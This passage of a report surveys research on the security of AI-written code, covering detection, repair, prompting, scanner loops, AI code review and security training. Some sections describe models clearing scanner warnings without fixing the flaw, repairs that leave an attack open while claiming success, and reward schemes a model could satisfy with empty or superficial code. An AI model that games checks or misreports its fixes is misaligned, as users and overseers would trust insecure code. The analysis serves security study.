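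Many of those ten models are old (one was GPT-3.5), but newer ones have the same weakness, at least when they see code in isolation. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and the smaller Gemma 4 on 64 pairs of functions. One function in each pair used memory the program had already released, and the other was the repaired version.

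The models' verdicts were correct 46% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They identified the right type of flaw in only 3% to 16% of the vulnerable functions. GPT-5.5 called both versions vulnerable in 44% of the pairs, so its correct verdict on the vulnerable version in those pairs doesn't show that it found the flaw. Claude Sonnet 5 often supported its answers with outside knowledge, such as a published vulnerability it believed matched the code, and 61% of those claims were wrong.

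Agents that can read the whole project also point to the wrong place. Yang and colleagues tested Claude Code and Codex on 41 endpoints with newly discovered access-control flaws, which the models could not have memorised from public advisories. Claude Code flagged 34 endpoints and Codex flagged 40, but only 21 and 23 of these, respectively, had a report within five lines of the code an attacker would exploit. This is a rough test, since a report can explain the cause correctly but cite a line further away.

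### When the answer is in another file or on the platform

Whether a function is safe often depends on code elsewhere. In 19% to 34% of their answers, the models that Hu and colleagues tested relied on claims about code or conventions they had not seen. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, called one operating-system function safe because the system supposedly always passes it a valid value, but nothing in the code the model had received supported that.

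The same gap can make a repair fail. In *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) asked models to fix a flaw involving disabled user accounts in XWiki, a program for running wikis. Kimi K2.7-Code added a check of a field called `disabled`, but XWiki has no such field, so the check had no effect. XWiki records this information in a field called `active`, which it defines in a file that the model had not received.

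An agent can open the missing file, but the invoicing app's payment key is a harder case. The agent could read every file in the project and still not learn who can open the key's folder on a Windows computer. This is an inference from the other cases, since these tests covered web applications, server scripts, Android checks and memory errors.

### Repairs that leave the flaw open

Liu and colleagues tested how well models could repair 46 published access-control flaws in six web applications. The models received a description of each flaw, so they did not have to find it. A repair counted only if it blocked a known attack and the application still passed its functional tests.

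Eight models that each gave a single answer repaired an average of 37.7% of the flaws. The agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, repaired 79.0%, and the agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, repaired 76.8%. Without an agent, Opus 4.8 repaired only 30.4%.

Much of that gap was unrelated to security. The models had to write their changes in a strict format, and 58% of Opus 4.8's changes contained mistakes that made them impossible to apply. When the researchers showed the models the error messages and let them try again, the average for the eight models rose to 51.2%. Letting them open other files in the project raised it to 66.0%.

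Failed repairs are especially dangerous for someone who cannot read code. Across all the models and agents, 810 repairs applied cleanly but failed at least one test. In 588 of these (73%), the application worked normally but the attack still succeeded, so the freelancer would see a working app and a message from the model saying it had fixed the problem. Another 169 repairs blocked the attack but broke something that legitimate users needed.

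Human programmers make faulty repairs too. The official fixes for five of the 46 flaws failed at least one of the researchers' tests. One of these flaws let patients open each other's appointments in OpenEMR, a medical-records program. The official fix stopped that, but it could also block patients from opening the first appointment on their own list. The project took nearly two years to correct this mistake, which a repair by Gemini 3.5 Flash avoided.

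### Finding real vulnerabilities

Models have nevertheless found many serious flaws that people had overlooked, including the one that Sygnia reported in a financial firm's sign-up app. Liu and colleagues cite a May 2026 Anthropic report on Project Glasswing, which used one of the most capable models to search widely used software for vulnerabilities. In its first month, the project found more than 10,000 that Anthropic rated High or Critical. Anthropic had disclosed 530 of these to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. Maintainers need time to check a report and release a fix, so the small number of patches doesn't show that the other reports were wrong, but maintainers have not publicly confirmed most of the 10,000.

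Yang and colleagues provide firmer evidence about access control. They built a tool in which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lists the records each endpoint touches and the checks that protect them. A separate program then traces whether each check really restricts the person making the request. They used the tool to find 112 previously unknown flaws in 44 of 57 popular open-source applications. They confirmed each one with a working attack on their own copy of the application and reported them all to the developers. In 41 cases the application checked permission for the wrong object, and in 40 it had no check.

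Models are also improving. The three 2025 models that wrongly flagged the error-log line detected 44 to 46 of 56 confirmed flaws in the same collection of code and repaired 42 to 44. In a test a year earlier, GPT-4o's rates were about 50%. But static scanners had first picked out all 56 flaws, so the results don't cover flaws that scanners miss.

A model can find many flaws and still have low recall. If it searches 1,000 projects that contain 50 flaws each and finds one flaw in ten, it finds 5,000 and misses 45,000. Nobody knows how many flaws remain in the software that Project Glasswing searched, so the number it found doesn't measure its recall.

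A tool can also find many bugs even if many of its reports are wrong, as long as someone checks them. When Yang and colleagues ran their tool on five complete applications, it flagged 385 of the 786 functions that handle requests. They read all 24 reports in the category ranked most certain, where the model had acknowledged the flaw and described an attack. Eight were real or plausible, seven had little impact and nine were wrong.

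People who hunt for vulnerabilities can discard the wrong reports and publish the rest, and what they miss does not count against them. The freelancer, however, needs assurance that no page shows one customer's invoices to another. A reviewer that finds nine out of ten pages with this flaw has done well by the hunters' standard, but the page it missed still exposes every invoice.

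## Can instructions, tools and second reviews reduce these errors?

Adding one sentence to the request can prevent many flaws. When Wu and colleagues reminded GPT-5.6-Sol to write secure code, the share of benchmark tasks on which its code both worked and was secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Scanners and second reviewers also find real flaws, though a repair can remove a warning without fixing the flaw. There is hardly any data on the methods best suited to missing permission checks, such as testing that the app refuses a customer who lacks permission.

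### A one-sentence reminder

Wu and colleagues reran four of their six models on all 450 tasks with an added instruction. It asked for code that met the functional requirements while being "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities", but didn't mention any specific danger.

| Model | Working code, with reminder | Working and secure, without reminder | Working and secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
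| GPT-5.6-Sol | 87.6% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.6% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 91.8% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.4% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

The reminder barely changed the share of working code, which rose for two models and fell for two, by at most 3.2 percentage points. Some of that change is probably chance, because there was only one attempt per task.

Even with the reminder, GPT-5.6-Sol wrote working but insecure code on about 41% of the tasks. The three models that improved reached about 50% on deserialization, path handling and memory safety, but stayed near the bottom on exposing private information and on fetching forbidden addresses. A general reminder can lead an agent to put a YAML parser in safe mode, which is the right choice for almost any uploaded file, but the agent can't learn from it which records the owner wants to withhold.

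Wu and colleagues conclude that the models still lack secure-coding knowledge. That may be true of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which gained only five tasks out of 450 and often wrote validation code that checked nothing. For the other three models, a missing rule explains the remaining failures on private data at least as well as a lack of knowledge does. Nearby insecure code also limits how much a reminder can help. In the ETH Zurich experiments, Sun and colleagues found that a similar reminder reduced copying of insecure code but did not stop it.

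### "Ready for production"

Deng and colleagues compared eight set-ups in their replay experiment on 70 flaws from their audit of live applications, with 210 runs of each set-up. The standard set-up used the mid-range model GPT-5.6-Terra, an ordinary harness and a short request in non-expert language, and each of the others changed one thing. No request mentioned the flaw the researchers were looking for.

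| Set-up | Runs in which the flaw returned | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54 | 25.7% |
| Request adds that the code should be ready for production | 23 | 11.0% |
| Harness adds a set of security instructions | 25 | 11.9% |
| Request adds that the code should be well structured | 48 | 22.9% |
| Request tells the agent to review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6-Sol) | 55 | 26.2% |
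| Weaker model (GPT-5.6-Luna) | 83 | 39.5% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 96 | 45.7% |

Asking for production-ready code worked about as well as loading a security "skill", a file of instructions that an agent reads before certain kinds of work. Each more than halved the number of returning flaws. The small gains from asking for well-structured code or a review of the changes could be due to chance.

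The production request does not mention security, yet it reduced hidden-rule flaws the most. These returned in 16 of 66 runs with the standard request and in four of 66 with this one. The model must therefore be able to work out many of the hidden rules, such as storing passwords safely, once it assumes that real people will use the software. It may often be able to work out that invoices should be private, too. It cannot work out a rule that only the owner knows, and neither this request nor the security skill would supply it.

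The production request did not help when the project's own instructions were unsafe. Those flaws returned in three of 12 runs, compared with one of 12 under the standard set-up, but there were too few runs to show that the request made things worse.

The detailed technical request clearly did harm. Deng and colleagues infer from the logs that the agents followed the specification more literally and used less of their own judgment. In the Terraform tests by Vargas and colleagues, however, listing the required security settings helped Claude Opus 4, but not GPT-5.4. A freelancer who pastes in a technical plan they do not understand may get a worse result than one who describes the app plainly and says real customers will use it.

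A stronger model helped only up to a point, and extended thinking made little difference in Shaw's cloud tests.

These percentages describe flaws that agents had already introduced once, so everyday rates should be lower. The experiment reported only whether the old flaw came back, not how often the new feature worked or whether the agent had added other flaws. For 22% of the combinations of flaw and set-up, three identical runs did not all give the same result. Half of the 70 flaws returned at least once under three or more set-ups, and no set-up prevented them all.

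Deng and colleagues did not test the production request and the security skill together, so it is unknown whether combining them would work better than using either alone.

### Write, scan, repair and rescan

A harness can also check the code itself and send the results back to the model. Suppose the agent writes a Terraform file that opens the invoice folder to the public:

1. The harness runs a static scanner on the file.
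2. The scanner reports the rule that the file breaks and the resource involved.
3. The harness passes this report to the model, which rewrites the file.
4. The harness scans the new file and repeats the process until no warnings remain or it reaches a limit.

This loop gives the model specific information that a general reminder lacks. Vargas and colleagues tested one round of it by giving each model the raw warnings from the scanners Trivy and Checkov and asking for a corrected file. They then scanned the corrected files that were valid Terraform.

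| Model | Passed Trivy before | Passed Trivy after | Passed Checkov before | Passed Checkov after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 233 of 410 | 172 of 346 | 35 of 410 | 72 of 346 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 172 of 401 | 133 of 341 | 2 of 401 | 34 of 341 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77 of 435 | 218 of 355 | 2 of 435 | 10 of 355 |

The two sets of files differ because files that had passed both scanners skipped the repair round. Nearly all of Claude Opus 4's 72 Checkov passes are therefore new. GPT-5.4's gain on Trivy is also real, since its 218 passes would be half of its original 435 files even if every missing file had failed.

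It is unclear whether Claude and Gemini got better or worse on Trivy. Vargas and colleagues attribute the lower rates to removing 64 Claude files and 60 Gemini files that had already passed both scanners. But only 35 Claude files and two Gemini files had passed Checkov, so most of the missing files must have dropped out for another reason. The repair may have broken them. WizardCoder, a small open model, went from 397 valid files to 171, although none had passed Checkov. Of those 171, 72 passed Trivy, compared with two of the original 397.

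Vargas and colleagues think Trivy's warnings are easier to act on because they point to a particular setting, while Checkov's often call for adding new resources, such as logging. More rounds would not help with access to the wrong folder, which neither scanner can detect.

#### Repairs that only satisfy the scanner

A scanner rule is an approximation of a security goal, and a model can satisfy the rule without meeting the goal. Suppose a simple rule forbids a bare asterisk in the `Resource` line of an access policy. The invoicing app's download program could have any of these lines:

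```json
"Resource": "*"
"Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::*"
"Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::invoice-pdfs/*"
```

The rule flags only the first, but the second still covers every storage folder in the account. Only the third limits the program to invoices.

*TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) tested for such false repairs. The researchers gave three older models a Terraform file and one Checkov warning, and asked for a minimal fix. The main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, cleared the warning in 80 of 96 cases. The researchers then compared Terraform's plans from before and after the repair, where Terraform could produce them, and reviewers judged whether the repair met the rule's purpose. They judged that all 23 of Gemini's repairs to planted flaws did, but that 10 of its 14 repairs to real projects cleared the warning without fixing the problem. GPT-4o did the same in nine of 14 cases, and Claude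 3.5 Sonnet in eight.

The 71% rate deserves little weight. When the researchers added supporting files so that Terraform could produce plans for more of the real projects, reviewers judged another 31 repairs and found none of them false. Across both groups, 10 of 45 repairs (22%) were false.

It is also unclear what the scanner had flagged. Nine of the 10 cases involve Checkov rule CKV2_AWS_11, which Alsaid and colleagues describe as a ban on wildcards in access policies, but Vargas and colleagues describe as a check that a network keeps traffic logs. If Vargas and colleagues are right, the remaining wildcards may have been a separate problem that nobody had asked the model to fix. Liu and colleagues provide firmer evidence because they tested access-control repairs with real attacks. Among the failed repairs, 73% left the application working but still open to the attack.

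#### Adding a model's review to the loop

*Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) describes a longer loop for checking and repairing Python programs. A Claude model writes a program, the scanners CodeQL and Bandit check it, and the same model separately reviews it for flaws. The software then adds background to the review, including known attack techniques, past vulnerabilities of the same type and advice on safe Python. The model uses this information to repair the program, and both scanners run again.

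Surikov ran 26 requests 10 times on each of four models, in two versions of the loop. Scanner warnings fell by 42% on average when the model received only its own review and the background, and by 57% when it also received the scanners' warnings. The reduction was smallest for Opus 4.8 (9% and 29%), which had the fewest warnings to begin with.

The first version is the fairer test, because in the second the model has already seen the warnings that determine its score. Surikov did not compare either version with a plain request to revise the program, so it is unclear whether the background information helped. Surikov also ran no functional tests, so a repair that deleted the risky feature would count as a success. Between 15% and 22% of repairs introduced at least one new type of warning, so repaired code is worth rescanning. Three of the 26 requests concerned incorrect permissions, but the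 paper does not report results by type of flaw.

A clean final scan would still be weak evidence that the code is secure. *Broken by Default* (2026) used Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, to prove that AI-written code contained 90 flaws. The scanner CodeQL found none of them.

### A second model as reviewer

The six models in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues avoided different vulnerabilities. At least one of them wrote working, secure code on 198 of the 450 tasks (44.0%), while the best single model, Claude Fable 5, did so on 113 (25.1%). Wu and colleagues infer that having a second model review the first model's code would cover more vulnerabilities than using a single agent.

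However, no model reviewed another's code in this experiment. The researchers counted a task as solved if any of six separate attempts passed, and they identified the passing attempts by running the hidden security tests. A user without those tests would not know which of six working versions of an app to keep. Picking one at random would succeed on 21.3% of the tasks on average, which is worse than using Fable 5 every time.

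The 44.0% is therefore the most a reviewer could achieve by choosing among these six attempts. A reviewer who also proposed repairs could in principle exceed it, but the pooled figure is not evidence that one would.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested code review by AI agents directly in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* Their benchmark, SecPRBench, contains 265 real changes that introduced vulnerabilities into nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. The reviewing agent sees the change, its description and the whole project, but gets no hint about the flaw. It gets credit only if Claude Opus 5.5 judges that it explained the cause correctly.

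| Reviewer | Flaws found | Estimated cost per review |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | $3.20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.2% | $0.60 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | $4.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | $0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 55.8% | $0.74 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.5% | $0.02 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | $3.33 |

The differences among the top four could be due to chance. All eight reviewers together found 91.3% of the flaws, but three of the leaders together found about 90%, so the other five added very little. This pooled figure is more useful than the one for writing code because a developer can read several reviews of the same change, though they still have to tell the correct report from the wrong ones.

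In 68% of the misses, the reviewer had flagged a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. On average, the reviewers found about half of the logic errors and nearly three quarters of the memory errors. The ownership check on invoice 17 is also a matter of logic, so this result is discouraging, but the benchmark covers only C, C++ and Rust and has little in common with a small web app. It did not measure repairs or the share of reports that were false alarms.

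#### What the coding companies offer

Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub now offer agents that review changes for vulnerabilities before developers merge them. GitHub added security reviews to its Copilot app in July 2026. Yang and colleagues tested two specialised security harnesses, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, keeping the model and its reasoning setting the same.

With OpenAI's Codex Security plugin, GPT-5.6-Sol found 47.5% of the flaws instead of 55.8%, mostly because it more often reported nothing, and the reviews cost about five times as much. Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised Claude Opus 5.5's detection rate by 7.7 percentage points on the changes it finished reviewing, at about ten times the usual cost. It also found six flaws that all eight ordinary reviewers had missed, but the report on each one listed more than a dozen findings, so a developer would have had to search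 for the important one.

The two comparisons show that a harness built for security does not necessarily review code better than an ordinary one. They cannot be used to rank the companies' tools, because the models, prompts and budgets differed.

#### Asking the same model again

The model that wrote the code can also do the second review. In *Broken by Default*, researchers returned 89 pieces of provably vulnerable code to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models recognised 70 (78.7%) as vulnerable. Because all the code was vulnerable, the test didn't measure how often the models would wrongly flag secure code.

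This seems to conflict with the experiment by Deng and colleagues, where telling the agent to review its changes made almost no difference. But the instructions differed. "Review your changes" does not mention security, and an agent can follow it by rerunning the functional tests. Agents in that experiment also sometimes recognised the danger but delivered the insecure code with a warning instead of fixing it.

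Deng and colleagues recommend that the harness block a task from finishing while a known risk remains open, and that it check, before an app goes online, that secret files are excluded and default passwords replaced. They did not test either idea. Blocking should help with risks that agents notice but leave unfixed, but an agent might learn to stop mentioning risks if that is the quickest way to finish.

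### Changing the platform and the tests

Instructions and reviews depend on a model noticing that something is missing. Four other measures depend less on this: defaults that deny access, tests that check that a second user gets no access, tests on every operating system the software supports, and formal checks of access policies. All four are sensible, but no published experiment appears to measure how much any of them reduces permission errors in AI-written apps.

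#### Closed defaults

With a closed default, such as the one Supabase introduced in 2026, a forgotten rule causes an error, so the benefit depends on how the agent fixes that error. In the replay experiment by Deng and colleagues, careless fixes for errors were the flaws most likely to return. The production request and the security skill each reduced their return rate from 48% to 26%, so combining either with a closed default might work better than the default alone.

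A useful study would have agents build the same apps on a database with open defaults and on one with closed defaults. The researchers would then count how many tables strangers could read, and how many apps still worked.

#### Tests that a second user gets no access

A refusal test makes the missing rule explicit in a form that the harness can run. For the invoicing app, it could look like this, where `login` is a helper that returns a logged-in visitor:

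```python
def test_invoice_17_is_private():
    maya = login("maya")   # owns invoice 17
    tom = login("tom")     # another customer

    assert maya.get("/invoices/17").status_code == 200
    assert tom.get("/invoices/17").status_code in (403, 404)
```

If the ownership check is missing, the app returns the invoice to Tom with status 200, the test fails, and the agent gets a specific error to fix.

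Benchmarks already use security tests of this kind to judge finished code, but the effect of giving agents such tests while they work is unknown. Agents are unlikely to write enough of these tests unprompted. In the archive-import task, for example, none of Kimi-K3's own checks used hostile input.

The freelancer would need a separate test for each page and action. Someone still has to state the rule, but a freelancer can write "customers may see only their own invoices" more easily than a database policy.

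#### Tests on each operating system

The invoicing app's payment key file needs the same kind of test, run from a second account on both Windows and Linux, because mode 0600 restricts access only on Linux.

This testing requires an extra machine with a second ordinary account, and it makes test runs longer. The machine must also match the customer's installation, because a file in a private profile folder would pass even if the customer's copy of the app stored it in a folder that other accounts can access.

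#### Formal checks of access policies

A test tries a few requests, while a formal policy checker reasons about all of them at once. It turns the policy into logical conditions and looks for a counterexample:

a request r such that the policy allows r, but the intended rule does not

If the download program is meant to read only invoices, a checker could show that the policy line `arn:aws:s3:::*` from the example above also allows a request to read `payroll/march.pdf`. That would expose a repair that satisfied the scanner but left access too wide.

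Alsaid and colleagues recommend this step for AI-written repairs and suggest AWS's IAM Access Analyzer, which would compare what a policy allows before and after the repair. They did not measure how many false repairs it would catch.

The method needs a precise statement of the intended access, which is the information most often missing from the request. It also covers only the cloud policy, not the ownership checks in the app's own code.

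## Can training reduce these errors?

Training can teach a small coding model to avoid the types of flaw its training covers. In some tests, the share of a model's code that was secure rose from about 60% to over 90%. The gains are smaller for other types of flaw, and some trained models write working code less often. Whether commercial models appear to get safer with each release depends on how researchers test them.

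### Do newer models write safer code?

According to Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), about 55% of AI-written functions passed its security scan, roughly the same share as two years earlier. The share that compiled rose from about 50% in 2023 to over 95%.

Veracode gives each model 80 short functions to complete, each from a comment describing what it should do. The tasks cover four weakness types and four programming languages, with five tasks for each combination. The instructions don't mention security, and every function can be written securely or insecurely. Veracode's own static scanner then checks the completed code.

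| Weakness type | Share of code that passed, spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% |
| SQL injection | 82% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% |
| Log injection (hostile input that forges log entries) | 13% |

*Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (Underhill, 2026) reports that six of the 11 models on Veracode's summer leaderboard scored between 50% and 53%. A model that always got cryptography and SQL right and the other two task types wrong would score exactly 50%. The plateau may therefore come largely from the choice of tasks. None of the four types is a missing permission check, so learning to protect invoice 17 would not raise a model's score.

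The leading models also score above the average. GPT-5 models with extended reasoning scored 70% to 72% in Veracode's tests, and GPT-5.5 led the summer leaderboard at 68%. Veracode writes that the gap between code that works and code that works securely is widening, but it checked only whether the code compiled, not whether it worked correctly.

Veracode sells the kind of scanning it recommends, so it benefits from alarming results, though that doesn't make its figures wrong. Using the same tasks each time is a strength. But a scanner that checks only one function can't detect whether the rest of the program cleans the input first, which matters for both low-scoring types.

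Tests that run the code can show progress when a scanner doesn't. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models of the same size, CodeLlama-7B from 2023 and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 2024. The newer model's share of secure code was lower on CyberSecEval, which checks code for insecure patterns (61.5%, down from 64.5%), but higher on CWEval, which runs the code (33.6%, up from 23.5%). Broken code can satisfy a scanner but seldom passes a test of what the program does. Much of the rise on CWEval probably came from better programming in general, because the newer model also passed far more of the functional tests.

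Both of those models are old and small. The Last Secure Code Benchmark tested its six larger models only once, so it can't show a trend. Some indirect evidence suggests that larger models have improved. In the code-review test by Yang and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol found far more of the flaws than the older GPT-5.6-Sol. Newer models also seem to respond better to a security reminder. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) found that asking for secure code raised the share of secure output by only two to five percentage points in four models of the time, whereas a one-sentence reminder nearly doubled GPT-5.6-Sol's combined rate in 2026. The tests differ, but this suggests that newer models can write code more securely than they do unprompted.

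### Training on flaws and their fixes

Early methods trained models on security fixes from public projects. Each fix provides two nearly identical versions of a program, one insecure and one secure, so a model can learn from the difference.

He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, built a method called SVEN using about 1,600 programs, paired as insecure and secure versions and covering nine weakness types. SVEN leaves the model unchanged and uses the lines that differ within each pair to train a short sequence of numbers, which is placed before every request to steer the model towards secure code. On 18 short tasks, the share of CodeGen-2.7B's code that was secure, as measured with the CodeQL scanner, rose from 59.1% to 92.3%. On HumanEval, a set of small programming problems, the share the model solved at the first attempt fell from 14.0% to 11.7%.

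Choosing the training examples carefully mattered more than having many of them. When He and Vechev trained on a collection 19 times larger that nobody had cleaned by hand, the generated code was less secure and worked less well.

The next method, SafeCoder, changes the model's own weights. One of its training pairs creates an encryption key. The insecure program asks for 1,024 bits, the secure one asks for 2,048, and the rest is identical. Training tries to make this number as small as possible:

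loss = −Σ log P(secure token) − Σ log(1 − P(insecure token))

P is the probability that the model gives to a token, and the sums cover only the tokens that differ between the two programs. The loss falls when "2048" becomes more likely and "1024" becomes less likely. SafeCoder mixes these pairs with ordinary instruction examples so that the model keeps its other skills.

Suitable pairs of vulnerable and fixed code are scarce. He, Vero and colleagues searched 145 million commits and ended up with 465 pairs, which they combined with SVEN's data. They trained six models with one to seven billion parameters and tested them on 60 short tasks. About 90% of the code the models wrote was secure, compared with 59% to 70% after the same training without the security examples. The share of HumanEval problems solved at the first attempt fell for all six models, by 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points.

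CodeQL confirmed the fixes used for training and also checked the results. The models may have partly learned to write code that passes CodeQL's checks, so the 90% figure could be too high.

### Training on generated examples

Because real fixes are scarce, later researchers had language models generate training material. ProSec (2024) trains a model to prefer the repaired version of generated code over the vulnerable one. PurpCode (2025) uses reinforcement learning, with feedback from fixed rules, to train a model to reason about security before it answers.

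Wu, Du and colleagues retested ProSec and SafeCoder alongside their own method, SecCoderX. Their combined score credits secure programs in proportion to how well they work and gives insecure programs zero. The table shows the average score across CyberSecEval and CWEval, out of 100.

| Security training | CodeLlama-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
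| SafeCoder | 17.2 | 19.5 | 20.2 |
| ProSec | 11.6 | 13.1 | 20.5 |
| SecCoderX | 21.9 | 31.9 | 35.8 |

SafeCoder and ProSec both left every model worse off than no security training, mainly because less of the code worked. That contradicts SafeCoder's original tests, where the losses were small. The retest may have been unfair to SafeCoder, though, because it used models that had already had instruction training, which SafeCoder's designers say it does not handle. The ProSec training data used for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had also been prepared for a different model, CodeLlama. The table is better evidence that these methods can do harm outside their intended setting than that they never work.

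### What a reward encourages

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same request, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The choice of score therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a model in training writes three versions of the invoice page:

| Version of the page (invented example) | Reward for functional tests only | Reward for security tests only | Reward only if both pass |
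|---|---|---|---|
| Shows any invoice to any logged-in customer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shows each invoice only to its owner | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shows everyone a blank page | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If training uses only functional tests, a page without an ownership check scores the same as a page with one, so the model isn't rewarded for adding the check. Using only security tests doesn't work either, because a blank page scores as well as the protected one and is much easier to write.

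A small pilot, *SecureCodeRL* (2026), shows that a security score can mean little by itself. It added a functional reward to a security reward and gave partial credit for code that at least ran. The scanner Bandit found no problems in the trained model's code, but the model passed at least one functional test on only 5% of the tasks. The pilot could not show a security gain because there were no warnings to reduce.

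Rewarding only code that passes both kinds of test requires someone to write both for thousands of tasks. SecCoderX avoids this cost with substitutes:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads known vulnerable code and writes requests that are likely to lead to the same flaw. This produced about 24,000 requests covering 24 weakness types.
2. A separate model with eight billion parameters learns to judge whether a piece of code contains a given type of flaw.
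3. The coding model writes ten answers to each request.
4. The judge checks each answer for the flaw, and a simple program compares the answer's length and structure with what the coding model wrote before training.

The reward for an answer is:

reward = F + V + L + V × L × (1 + A)

F is 1 if the answer has the right format. V is 2 if the judge finds no flaw and 0 otherwise. L is 1 if the answer is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the original, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 otherwise. A measures structural similarity, from 0 to 1.

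For the invoice page, with F at 1 and an assumed similarity of 0.8 for every version except the empty one, the formula gives these scores:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Protected page of similar length | 7.6 |
| Open page of similar length | 2.0 |
| Empty answer | −3.0 |
| Protected page 60% longer than the original | −6.2 |

The formula solves the blank-page problem, but it gives long fixes lower scores. If the original page had six lines and the ownership check added four, the secure page would score lower than the open one. The score is also computed without running the code, so a page of the right length and shape that opens the wrong invoice could get the maximum score.

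The judge is unreliable too. On four collections of labelled code, it caught 81% of the flaws, but 41% of its alarms were wrong. It still helps training. When Wu, Du and colleagues removed the judge's part of the reward, the share of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's code that was secure fell from 54.0% to about 48%, almost the same as before training.

The reported improvement of about 10% in SecCoderX's combined score is relative, and equals between 2 and 3.5 points in the retest table. On CWEval alone, the combined score fell by 0.9 points for CodeLlama-7B and rose by 3.9 for the smaller Qwen model and 1.4 for the larger one. A gain of 1.4 points corresponds to fewer than two of CWEval's 119 tasks. Most of the average improvement for CodeLlama-7B and the larger Qwen model came from CyberSecEval, which uses another language model to judge whether the code works instead of running tests on it.

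SecCoderX at least avoided the heavy losses of the other methods. After training, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved slightly more ordinary programming problems on the first attempt, but its functional score on CWEval fell by four points.

Wu, Du and colleagues conclude that models already know how to write secure code and that training with a suitable reward gets them to use that knowledge. Consistent with this, Sun and colleagues found that agents could often name the flaws in their own code when asked. If the conclusion is right, training has to change when a model uses its knowledge, which should be easier than teaching the model something new.

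### Warnings in infrastructure code

*GenSIaC* (Li, Grella and colleagues, 2025) applies security training to infrastructure as code. The researchers built 22,000 training examples from scripts for the configuration tools Ansible, Chef and Puppet. A static scanner called GLITCH found weaknesses in these scripts, and the researchers marked each one with a comment above it. Half of the examples taught a model to write a script with such comments, and the other half taught it to add them to an existing script.

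A test of CodeLlama-13B used 148 scripts with 229 confirmed weaknesses of nine types. After training, the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number from 0 to 1, rose from 0.276 to 0.771 for writing scripts and from 0.303 to 0.858 for inspecting them. GPT-4, without this training, scored 0.549 and 0.592. The trained model's scripts also worked better, according to GPT-4's ratings.

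These scores measure how well the model warns about weaknesses, not how secure its scripts are. In one example, the trained model writes a comment about a password in the script and then includes the password anyway. Li and colleagues argue that fixing many such weaknesses requires information from the user, as it does with a password. The comment helps an engineer who reads it, but the freelancer would probably run the script without reading it.

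The comparison with GPT-4 is also biased towards the trained model, because the answer key contains only weaknesses that GLITCH had flagged and the researchers had confirmed. GPT-4 had not learned GLITCH's categories, and a correct warning about any weakness outside the key presumably counted as a mistake.

### New weaknesses, larger projects and unstated rules

SVEN improved code security less on weakness types outside its training data. The share of CodeGen-2.7B's code that was secure rose by 33 percentage points on the nine weakness types in the training data, by 24 on four others, and by only 8 on another 13.

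Some of the transfer may have been shallow. After SVEN training, the model more often chose the safe mode of a YAML parser, the defence that Kimi-K3 missed in the archive-import task. The training data never used that parser's safe mode, but He and Vechev point out that it did contain other functions with names beginning with `safe_`. The model may have learned to prefer the prefix. That preference helps when the safe function has the prefix, but it doesn't help enforce a rule that customers may see only their own invoices, because no function name indicates that rule.

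SafeCoder transferred less well to weakness types outside its training data. He, Vero and colleagues tested four of their models on such weaknesses. Mistral-7B improved by almost 10 points, but the other three changed by between −4 and +1 points.

The training studies also used much smaller tasks than those in a real project. Wu and colleagues report that solutions in CWEval average ten lines, while even the smallest tasks in their own benchmark remove an average of 155 lines. In a larger project, a model trained to write secure code might still copy insecure code nearby. Testing SecCoderX or a similar method on the paired projects that Sun and colleagues built would show whether training makes a model less likely to do this.

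Unstated rules are harder still, and current models already score worst on them. SecCoderX's judge receives one piece of code and the name of a weakness type. The code for invoice 17's page doesn't show whether the owner wants invoices to be private. Training could still teach models a useful assumption, such as that a record with a `customer_id` belongs to that customer, though the assumption would sometimes be wrong.

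Wu and colleagues propose training agents to write code, test its security by attacking it, and then repair it. They also propose scoring agents during training on whether they considered who might misuse the software. They have not tried either idea. An agent trained this way might learn to log in as Tom and request Maya's invoice, which none of the rewards described here would teach directly.

### File permissions

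The training results provide little evidence about platform permissions. SVEN's tests included three tasks on incorrect file permissions, an error type absent from its training data. Results on two of them improved slightly or stayed the same. On the third, which asked for a file with restricted access, the share of secure code fell by about 20 points. One task is not enough to show that security training harms permission handling, but it gives no sign that improvements on other types of error carry over to permissions.

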